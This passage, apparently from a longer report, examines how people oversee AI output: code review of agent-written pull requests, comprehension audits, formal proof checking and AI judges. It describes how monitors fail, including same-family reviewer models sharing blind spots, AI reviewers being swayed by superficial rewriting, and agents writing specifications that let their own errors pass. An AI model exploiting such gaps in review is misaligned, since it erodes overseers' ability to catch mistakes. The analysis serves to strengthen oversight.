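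A better test would hold the software and its threshold fixed and randomly assign women to different reading arrangements. The first group's mammograms might go through MASAI's triage, the second group's to two radiologists with a safety alert, and the third group's to one radiologist and an independent AI. Comparing the groups would show which part of the arrangement leads to the extra cancers being found. Repeating every arrangement with a second program would show whether better software or a better arrangement makes more difference, and whether the best arrangement depends on the software.

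Such a trial would need about 93,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 6.4 from 5.4 cancers per 1,000 women. To have the same chance of distinguishing 6.4 from 5.9, it would need nearly 390,000 in each group, or nearly 780,000 in total. England began a trial of AI in breast screening in November 2026 that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). That would be slightly too few for the second comparison.

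ScreenTrustCAD needed far fewer women because each woman served as her own comparison. But its radiologists always worked as one of two human readers, so it can't show how a radiologist reads when she knows that no colleague will read the images after her. What radiologists know about a case seems to affect how they read it. In PRAIM, they typically spent 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag or alert. Some of that difference may be because the tagged images were easier to read.

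### From mammograms to AI agents

These results may not carry over to AI agents. Screening is a narrow task in which every reader of a case looks at the same four or so images and decides whether to recall the patient. A single risk score can therefore sort the cases, and a second opinion takes a minute or less. The biologist's agent can go wrong in its choice of wells, its growth model or its wording, and a second person might need hours to check its work. Sánchez makes a similar distinction between bounded detection tasks such as mammography and colonoscopy, where AI support improved doctors' performance, and open-ended diagnosis, where it didn't in Goh and colleagues' trial.

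The software's output was also unusually stable. MASAI used one version of one program, with images from one manufacturer's machines, for 20 months. Even in screening, keeping a threshold accurate is difficult. Dembrower and colleagues set theirs using older images, and detection increased more than they had intended. The Scottish programme paused changes to its scanners in case they affected the AI. The model behind an agent may change several times a year, and an agent can take different steps each time it runs the same task. A threshold that sends the right cases to a person may therefore stop doing so within a month.

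Screening radiologists have a lot of practice, and 11 of the 16 in the MASAI trial read more than 5,000 examinations a year. They also had meetings to resolve disagreements long before AI was introduced, so they could use those meetings to consider the cases it flagged. In most laboratories and software teams, nobody has read thousands of agent traces, and there is no established way to resolve a disagreement between an agent and its reviewer.

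Finally, screening programmes learn about many of their mistakes. A biopsy settles most alarms within weeks, and a cancer registry reveals many of the misses within two years. If the biologist's agent discards the wells that showed the compound working, she will probably drop the compound, and she has no registry to reveal the mistake later.

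## When output outgrows review in software engineering

Programmers on most software teams read each other's code before it goes into the product, a practice called code review. A programmer submits a finished change as a pull request, which contains the altered lines and a description of their purpose. Colleagues comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve the request, and someone then merges it into the shared code. Code review catches defects and keeps the team informed about how its product works.

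Agents have made pull requests much faster to write, but a colleague still needs about as long to read one. The amount of work waiting for review in a software team can double within a year, whereas breast-screening programmes know roughly how many mammograms to expect and can hire radiologists accordingly.

### A queue near its limit

Suppose a reviewer can handle 10 pull requests a day. If they arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, the simplest model of a queue gives the average time from a request's arrival to the end of its review as

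1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number she can handle per day and λ is the number that arrive. At 8 arrivals a day, each request takes half a day. At 9.5, each takes two days, although arrivals have risen by less than a fifth. She now has so little spare time that the backlog from one busy day lasts for many days. At 12 arrivals a day the queue never settles, and after a month of 20 working days about 40 requests are waiting.

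Rework also uses up her capacity. If she sends back a fifth of everything she reads and must reread it in full when it returns, 8 new requests a day become 10 reviews a day, which is already her limit.

A team with more pull requests than it can review carefully can let the queue grow, review each request less thoroughly, or merge some without review. Suppose a team used to receive 100 requests a month, 10 of them defective, and its reviewers caught 60% of the defective ones, so four got through. Agents then double the volume, while the error rate and the hours for review stay the same. If reviewers read a random half of the requests as carefully as before and skip the rest, about 14 of the 20 defective ones get through. If they read everything in half the time and catch only 40% of the defective ones, 12 get through. If they can identify a riskier half that contains 16 of the 20, and read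 only that half with the original care, about 10 get through.

A sufficiently better model would help more than any of these choices. At an error rate of 2%, four of the 200 requests would be defective, and the team could merge them all unread without letting through more defects than before.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of requests as AI-authored, and the median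 request had grown from 35 to 61 lines.

The number of requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
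| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company responded in all three ways open to an overloaded team. Its queue grew. Among merged requests that received a written human review, the slowest tenth once took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours before falling to about 73. Reviewers also wrote comments on a smaller share of requests. Volume tripled while coverage fell, so the number of requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

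Yet the median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful human review, which it spread over far more code.

This site was close to ideal for AI adoption because it had many new code repositories and no limit on spending for AI tools, so output may grow more slowly elsewhere. But even a one-fifth increase in output may be more than a firm's reviewers can handle if they were already almost fully occupied.

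### Conflicting evidence from public projects

Four studies published between May and October 2026 examined public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They appear to disagree about whether people are reviewing AI-written code less or more.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, May 2026) covered 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had visible human participation. But in projects where the study also included pull requests by people, humans took part in 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's. In those projects, 29% of the agents' requests had no recorded review, which implies about 74% in the other projects. The choice of projects therefore made much more difference than whether an agent or a person had written the code.

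About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of those on people's pull requests. A reviewer could give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or without reading it at all.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 agent-written requests in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written requests in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

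Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, because a reviewer who approves a request usually has less to say than one who rejects it. The agents received updates during the year, so their code may have improved, and the study did not measure code quality.

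The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. In the simple queue above, a rise from 8 to about 9.4 arrivals a day would multiply the average wait by the same factor. Reviewers may also have put off agents' requests in favour of other work.

The July study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), found a change in the opposite direction. It sampled 3,000 projects that had requests from both agents and people, and could trace 2,860 of them. The share of merged agent requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the share for human-written requests stayed at about 14%.

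*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) compared code review in early 2024 with code review from late 2025 to mid-2026. It covered the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. In the later period, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with detected AI use, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally.

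The rate of comments fell much more. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand changed lines on AI-assisted requests as they had on requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on other requests. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor's code output had risen by 183%. Combining the lower comment rates with the increase in code suggests that the total number of comments hardly changed or rose a little. This calculation is rough because the figures cover different sets of requests, but it matches what happened at the company with the mandate.

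Review coverage was lowest for 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 requests in one quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these requests, down from about 50% in early 2024. Bodkin and colleagues found that the later figure was 40% among projects active throughout, so part of the fall came from a change in which projects were active.

### What the differences explain

The studies define both AI-written code and human review in different ways.

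| Study | Latest data | AI-written code identified by | Counts as human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Labels in a public dataset of agents' requests | A written comment from a person |
| Agarwal, Miller and colleagues | February 2026 | Account names, branch names and commit data | Any person in the review thread, even only the one who ran the agent |
| He and colleagues | April 2026 | The company's own label | A comment or silent approval by someone other than the author |
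| Bodkin and colleagues | June 2026 | Traces of AI use in the request | A formal review by someone other than the author |

The May and July studies appear to conflict on one point because they cover different periods. The May study's data end in mid-2025, when the July study also found that more than half of merged agent requests had no human review. That share then fell to 12%. Some of the fall may reflect cautious projects adopting agents later, rather than early adopters changing their habits.

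The measured rate of human review can depend as much on how review is defined as on what reviewers do. Duma and colleagues don't count a silent approval as review, because they can't tell it from neglect. By their standard, the company in the mandate study would have had a human review rate of about 21% in April 2026 instead of 68%.

The rate of independent review for agent-written code depends on whether the person who ran the agent counts as a reviewer. Averaged over projects in the July study, someone other than the submitter took part in about 25% of merged agent requests, compared with 48% of human-written ones. In another 40% of agent requests, the only person involved was the one who had run the agent. If the agent is considered the author, that person counts as an independent reviewer, and the agent figure rises to about 66%, well above the human one. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues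 regard this reading as defensible, along with the stricter one that the agent is a tool and the person is checking her own work. The stricter reading seems safer for catching errors, because a person who misunderstood the task when she wrote the instructions will probably miss the same misunderstanding in the code.

The June and July studies are easier to reconcile, since one measured how reviewers treat the requests they review and the other measured whether anyone reviews a request at all. More requests can get a review while each review becomes lighter. Reviewing more requests could even cause some of the lighter reviews, because a project that starts reviewing routine changes it used to merge unread will give its reviewers more requests that deserve quick approval.

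The studies still differ in that human review fell at the company and rose in the public projects in the July study. The company started from nearly universal review and tripled its volume. It also introduced automated review and, late in the period, approved some requests automatically. The public projects started by merging most agent code unread. At the company, AI-authored requests were no less likely to get a human review than other requests by the same person in the same month, so the fall was not confined to agents' code. Together, the studies are better evidence of a change in the depth of review than in its coverage. People comment less per line or per request than they used to, whether or not a larger share of requests gets some review.

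### Review activity and defects

None of the four studies of public projects measured defects, so their data can't be used to calculate the detection rate, which is the share of defects that reviewers catch. Comments per line can fall because reviewers have stopped reading closely, but also because the code is better, AI tools write longer code, or an automated reviewer has already made the obvious comments.

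He and colleagues came closest to measuring the consequences. They first looked at reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, which declined slightly as a share of all requests. But there were three times as many requests, so the total number of reverts rose, and the smaller share doesn't mean that fewer defects got through.

They then looked at follow-up fixes, which should be more common if review was letting more defective AI-written code through. Within seven days of merging an AI-authored request, authors were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other requests. But they were also about five points more likely to open a request for a new feature, which defects shouldn't cause. People who used AI were busier in general. The estimated excess of fixes over features was 0.3 points (p = 0.78), so the test showed no clear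 sign of extra defects.

That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +2.4 points, so a couple of extra fixes per hundred requests are still possible. Some of the fixes counted may also be unrelated to the request, since authors opened a bug fix within a week after nearly half of all requests and the data don't show whether it touched the same files. The test misses repairs by colleagues and, even in its longer version, defects that take more than 14 days to appear.

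A more basic limit is that the test compares AI-authored requests with others merged in the same months. Human review became thinner for both, so if that let more defects through in all the company's code, the two groups would still look alike. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers also opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many requests overall. They may have been fixing old bugs that nobody had previously had time for, or new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues had no issue-tracker data to show which.

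People who put capability first can reasonably point out that the share of requests with written human comments nearly halved without a visible surge in reverts. Either the comments had been catching few serious defects, or something else made up for their loss. But automated review spread during the same months, so we can't conclude from the company's experience that its developers' code would have been as sound with no review at all.

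### How developers review agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The paper appeared in June 2026, but the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the agents were weaker and most participants gave them small tasks.

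Developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote anything. They set limits on what it could do, drafted a plan with it and broke the work into pieces small enough to test. One participant sometimes wrote the central piece of code by hand and let the agent do the rest. Few developers watched agents at work. Another participant would stop an agent that had gone wrong, rewrite the instructions and start again, because redirecting it midway didn't work.

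Most of the remaining effort went into reading the finished code, which developers found harder than reading their own. One developer who wanted to change a font size spent quite some time working out where to do it. After each correction, the developer had to read all the code again, because the agent might have altered other parts while fixing the fault.

Participants coped by taking four shortcuts. Some judged the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. They looked for anything odd by skimming file names, summaries and the agent's stated reasons. When they lacked the knowledge to judge the agent's work, they tended to trust it. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said of its code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

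Dhanorkar and colleagues see these as necessary adaptations, and they may be sensible for a prototype. But each misses a particular kind of error. Judging the plan doesn't reveal departures from it, and passing tests don't rule out errors in cases the tests leave out. The last shortcut is the most worrying, because the agent gets the least scrutiny where the developer is least able to notice a mistake. Interviews with 17 people can't show how often these shortcuts let defects through.

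Reviewers have even less information when a pull request comes from a stranger. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents didn't reject pull requests just because AI wrote them, but they wanted a limited change with a reason that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when these are missing.

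Requiring a rationale for submitted code would move some of the review work back to the person who ran the agent. This would let a reviewer handle more requests a day, and it may also discourage people from submitting code they don't understand. But an agent can also write a convincing rationale, so the requirement only helps if a person takes responsibility for it. The survey records what people say they would do and doesn't test whether such rules reduce defects.

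### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues measured review activity to support a proposal for companies that build the most advanced AI models. At these companies, agents write most of the new code, and some researchers have largely stopped reading it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose comprehension audits to test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it.

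An independent auditor would choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team. The team would then get short notice of a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, similar to a thesis defence. Team members would have to explain how the work was designed, how the code behaves, why they made their main choices and what the results show. They could use AI to find and display material but not to answer. They would not have to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field understands, and it would be enough for someone on the team to be able to answer each important question.

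The auditor would grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team had fixed the gap. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Individuals would face no penalty, to give them less reason to bluff.

The scheme adds a fourth option for an overloaded team, which is to slow production to a rate that people can follow. Audits also cope with volume better than review does, because the number needed depends on how common failures are and not on how much work there is. If a share r of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

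1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, whether the company produces a thousand contributions a quarter or ten thousand. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. But a single failure is little evidence of how widespread the problem is, since 17 audits would find at least one 58% of the time even at the 5% rate. The number of failures is more informative, because 17 audits would find about four on average at the 25% rate and fewer than one at the 5% rate.

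Sampling also weakens the scheme as a check on errors. A reviewer can fix the request in front of her, but an audit can improve the contributions it doesn't select only by changing how people behave. Bodkin and colleagues expect it to do so, citing an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

A team can also explain a design fluently and still have overlooked a fault in it, and code may work perfectly even if nobody understands it. Someone who trusts the models could argue that a company would do better to use its experts' time elsewhere, particularly as the auditors would have to be the same kind of scarce experts. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown AI review to be adequate by itself, and that until someone does, people need to understand what they approve. They acknowledge that competition could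 lead companies to weaken the audits, and that teams might cram for them. No company has tried the scheme, so its failure rates, costs and effect on defects are unknown.

### The backlog in science

Science can develop a similar bottleneck in laboratory testing. If agents suggest hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, the untested ones pile up and testing limits the pace of research.

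A backlog of untested hypotheses is less alarming than a backlog of code that may already be running, because the hypotheses do no harm while they wait. If the biologist's agent suggests 20 compounds a week and her laboratory can test five, she can choose the five from a longer list than before. Her results may improve if she or the agent can tell which suggestions are promising. She has the software team's problem only if she starts treating untested suggestions as findings.

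## Checks that do not rely on human attention

A machine can run some checks on every output without getting tired. People then spend less time judging individual outputs, but they have to know what the checks do and don't cover.

### Statement, proof and checker

The strictest check of this kind is formal verification. Someone writes a claim in a formal language, a person or model writes a proof in the same language, and a small program checks the proof. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Written formally, it becomes

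for all whole numbers m and n, there is a whole number k such that 2m + 2n = 2k

The proof sets k = m + n and cites the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). The checker confirms that this rule is available and fits the case exactly. If a model proposes k = mn instead, no rule turns 2m + 2n into 2mn, so the checker rejects the proof, however persuasive the model's explanation is.

A proof can have millions of steps, but a proof checker treats each one the same way. Kleppmann therefore argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a model writing proofs hallucinates, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model tries again.

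People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Someone formalising the claim about even numbers might use m twice by mistake and write 2m + 2m = 2k. The checker would accept a proof of this, but the proof would only cover adding an even number to itself. People also have to review the assumptions, because every proof rests on axioms that the checker takes for granted, and an unfinished proof may contain steps that its writer has marked as true without proving them.

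*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines describing the required properties and the processor's behaviour. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, but this leaves them much less to read, about one line for every 250 lines of proof.

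Mistakes in those lines can be easy to miss. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI can write verified code, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. The people who built the benchmark had accepted all 80. The audit shows that experts can approve a formal statement that doesn't mean what they intended, though a team protecting a messaging app would presumably take more care.

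### A proof checked in a day

The local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, holds roughly that extreme focusing of waves is brief, so a wave is much less concentrated at a typical moment than at its most focused. On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model found a proof for every dimension, and a version in the proof language Lean was ready the next day, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. By comparison, Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

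No mathematician had to read the local smoothing proof to establish that its steps were valid. Experts still had to compare the formal statement with Sogge's conjecture, including its definition of a wave and its measure of concentration, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

A proof can be checked without mathematicians understanding why the result is true. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them.

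Formal statements sometimes go unchecked for a while. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed four days after the release that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The collection included a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as Fortnow notes in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

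A formal theorem can also cover less than the papers published with it. In December, OpenAI posted six papers about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and the accompanying Lean proof establishes that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also argue that there are infinitely many, which the Lean theorem doesn't cover. The Lean proof takes a different route from the lead paper, so it confirms the paper's central conclusion but doesn't check its argument.

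### What the software proofs guarantee

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The project turned these tests into formal statements, and Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

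The proofs show that the test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB. Testing could never establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. While working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

The guarantee still falls well short of showing that the libraries are safe. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that it applies to 239 entry points, so it doesn't cover functions that the test programs never call. It also applies to a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V processors. A library compiled for x86, the processor design in most PCs and servers, needs its own proof because its machine code is different. Leip notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86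 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) that x86 is much more widely used than RISC-V but harder to model.

The proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (assertions are conditions that a programmer has written into the code), but they don't show that the output is right. A library could silently drop every second entry in a file and still satisfy the formal statement, unless an assertion forbade it. When a published standard defines the right output, a proof can show that the code conforms to it, as the same project did for the zlib compression code in Linux.

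Most software has no such standard. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work, and reports that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. No one can prove that a program follows a rule until someone has written the rule down. Even a system with formally verified parts can have gaps elsewhere. Gunton gives the example of SP1 Hypercube, which produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Its developers had announced that its core components were formally verified, but reviewers later found previously unknown gaps.

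Trying to prove properties of code can be a good way to find bugs. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, says that frontier models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked to construct proofs (Backlist, *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client*, 2026). If so, giving a model a different task can make it a better reviewer, but this is the company's account of its own work rather than a controlled comparison. Tolmach and Klaus, in *The proof is in the spec* (2026), think the method finds bugs because it forces people and models to spell out their assumptions. They add that finding bugs this way doesn't show that the code is correct, and that the hard part is now deciding what to prove. Their company sells verification services, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

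### Tests and repeated experiments

Most programmers rely on tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test might give a sorting program the numbers 3, 1 and 2 and expect 1, 2 and 3. A program that always returns 1, 2 and 3 would pass. Adding tests makes this sort of failure less likely, but they still only sample the program's behaviour. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it, while an attacker can search for that input. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, cite research showing that AI-written code can pass its tests and still contain security flaws.

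A proof covers every input, but it shows only that the program meets the formal statement, which may require too little. If the statement for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The statement must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. An agent that writes both the code and its tests or formal statement may build the same misunderstanding into both, in which case the check will pass even though the code is wrong.

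In a laboratory, the closest equivalent to running a test again is repeating the experiment. Suppose one in ten of the compounds an agent suggests works, and an experiment detects 80% of those but gives a positive result for 5% of the others. About 64% of positive results are correct. Among compounds that test positive in two independent experiments, about 97% work.

But each repetition takes the biologist another plate of yeast and another day, and experiments with animals or patients can take months. Faster computing doesn't remove the need for physical tests. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes speeding up more than 30 biological models about fourfold on average, and announces a protein design competition with laboratory tests of over 5,000 designs.

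Repeating an experiment with the same method also does not reveal errors in that method. If the biologist's agent again discards every flat growth curve, the second experiment will underestimate the compound's effect just as the first did.

### AI reviewers

A second model can review work that nobody has formalised. It is fast and doesn't get bored, but unlike a proof checker, it can accept a bad argument.

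*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) studied agent-written pull requests on GitHub that had received review comments but no formal approval or rejection.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only automated reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% |

The researchers also took the 98 requests in the top row that were closed without merging and searched their automated comments for keywords about serious problems, such as crashes and security flaws. In 60% of these requests, at most 30% of the comments raised such a problem. The average share of comments that did so was below 60% for 12 of the 13 reviewing tools.

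Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that automated reviewers should assist people rather than replace them, but their evidence is weak. Pull requests that no person commented on may have been unwanted, and closing a faulty request is a good outcome. They also didn't score comments on merged requests, so they can't show that poor comments led teams to abandon the others. Some of the 13 tools were security scanners rather than general reviewers.

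Xu and colleagues used GitHub's introduction of Copilot Reviewer in February 2025 as a natural experiment. After projects adopted the AI reviewer, maintainers received many more pull requests and had more review work. Over time, people submitted fewer requests, while the increase from bot accounts persisted. Requests from people moved through review faster, but those from bots took longer. Most of the bots followed fixed rules, and only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, which submitted 1.7% of all requests.

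Human maintainers still decided what to merge, so the AI reviewer sped up part of their work but also brought them more of it. In the queue described in the last section, review capacity and arrivals both rise, and the wait can get longer if arrivals rise more. These results cover workload and speed, but don't show whether more defects got through.

In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested an AI judge on 1,285 exchanges in which an AI assistant at the Mayo Clinic responded to patients having surgery or other procedures. Physicians judged 357 of the responses wrong. The AI judge, working separately, flagged 322 of those (90.2%) and 50 of the 928 correct ones (5.4%).

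If physicians reviewed only the responses the judge flagged, they would read 372 instead of 1,285, and 3.8% of the responses they didn't read would be wrong. False alarms matter more when the assistant is better, because they make up a larger share of the flags. If only 2% of the assistant's responses were wrong and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about three in four flags would be false alarms. Some of the 50 false alarms may reflect a stricter standard rather than a mistake, since in half of them the judge flagged the response as incomplete or not specific enough.

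The assistant and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so review can be useful even when the two share a model. The judge had advantages the assistant lacked, including an additional knowledge base and a detailed procedure based on the physicians' criteria. Some failures were also easy to spot, such as responses that lacked the necessary information. The study had no judge from another model family, so it can't show how many of the 35 missed errors were due to shared blind spots. Collaco and colleagues also cite a study of answers to health workers' questions in which the best AI judge matched clinicians on only four of 11 criteria.

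### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from the same family tend to share misconceptions. Suppose an agent produces 100 wrong analyses. Sixty contain slips that vary from run to run, and 40 result from a misconception, such as the belief that flat curves always mean faulty sensors. If a reviewer model from the same family catches 80% of the slips but only 10% of the misconceptions, it misses 48 of the wrong analyses.

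If another reviewer from that family then catches the same shares of the remaining errors, about 35 are left, nearly all misconceptions. If the reviewer instead comes from a different family and catches half the misconceptions, about 20 errors are left. These numbers are invented, but they show why repeated review within one family may quickly stop helping. In Tanveer's olympiad pilot, a reviewer from another family helped more than self-review did, which fits this pattern.

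Chowdhury and Ferdous note that automated reviewers often check code written by agents from the same provider. Using a reviewer from a different provider doesn't guarantee an independent check. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which AI reviewers of scientific papers gave more uniform assessments than human reviewers did, and superficial rewriting with AI could manipulate the AI reviewers' scores. Several models can therefore agree on a paper because its style biases their scores in the same direction.

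### What makes a checked output trustworthy

People who prioritise capability can point out that formal proof removes the human reader from most of the work, and that better models made this practical. In May 2026, Meta published AI-written formalisations of 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine describes these formalisations as riddled with errors. In September, Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. Machines can also catch errors that human referees missed. While formalising a famous classification theorem, the company Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

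But nobody has to trust these models to accept their proofs. Suppose a model keeps trying until its output passes a check. It gets each attempt wrong with probability p, every correct output passes, and a share w of wrong outputs passes too. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is then

pw/(pw + 1 − p)

| Model error rate per attempt | Wrong after a test that passes 10% of wrong outputs | Wrong after a check that passes none | Average attempts with the stricter check |
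|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.4% | 0% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 47% | 0% | 10 |

With the weaker test, the final output still depends heavily on the model, because a poor model that can keep trying will often get a wrong answer past the test. With the stricter check, a better model needs fewer attempts and solves problems that a weaker one never would, but an accepted proof is equally sound whichever model wrote it.

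Formal proof therefore supports the structural view on trust, but the model's capability determines how much work can pass the check. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major problems to its model to get the 372 results it released in October. A better checker could not have produced more results. This kind of check also involves very little human review of individual outputs, so it doesn't support requiring a person to approve each one.

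The zero in the table holds only if the formal statement is right. If 3% of statements don't mean what people intended, up to 3% of the accepted outputs may fail to do what people wanted, and retrying can't fix that. A better model may write better statements, but then people must either trust the model or read the statements themselves.

### Expert work without such a check

In the October release that included local smoothing, OpenAI also announced a result in computer science and one in physics. Lean checked the mathematics and the computer science, but the physics result went to a group of experts that included Nobel laureates, as 杨 reports. The physics result concerns the mathematical existence of the theory of the strong nuclear force, so someone could in principle formalise it. But a proof could not establish that the theory describes nature, because that takes experiments.

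Much expert work has no formal statement of what would make it correct. A diagnosis of pneumonia can't be proved like a theorem, and a doctor who recommends surgery has to weigh its benefits against risks that patients value differently. Later events settle some of these questions. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and the actual path of a hurricane shows how good the forecast was, though too late to correct it. But later events may never reveal that a literature review gave too little weight to an important paper.

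Programs can still check parts of these tasks, such as whether a drug dose is within the permitted range or whether a cited paper exists. The biologist could use one to confirm that each of the 96 wells appears either in the analysis or on the list of exclusions. It would work as well on the hundredth plate as on the first, and no well could be left out without her being able to see it. She would still have to decide whether a flat curve meant a faulty sensor or a compound that worked.

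## Authority, time and skill

The biologist can judge a flat curve because she analysed plates by hand for years before she had an agent. If the agent does every analysis from now on, her judgement may fade, and a student who joins the laboratory next year may never develop it. Engineers faced the same problem decades ago in chemical plants and cockpits, where machines took over routine control but people remained responsible for emergencies.

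### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how automating a process can make the operator's remaining work more difficult. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The remaining work is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

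Taking over a process requires skills that monitoring it doesn't exercise. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only monitored for years may have become a novice again, and a takeover usually requires more skill than normal operation because something is already wrong. The operator also needs a feel for what the process is currently doing, which takes time to build. In plants with manual control, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it.

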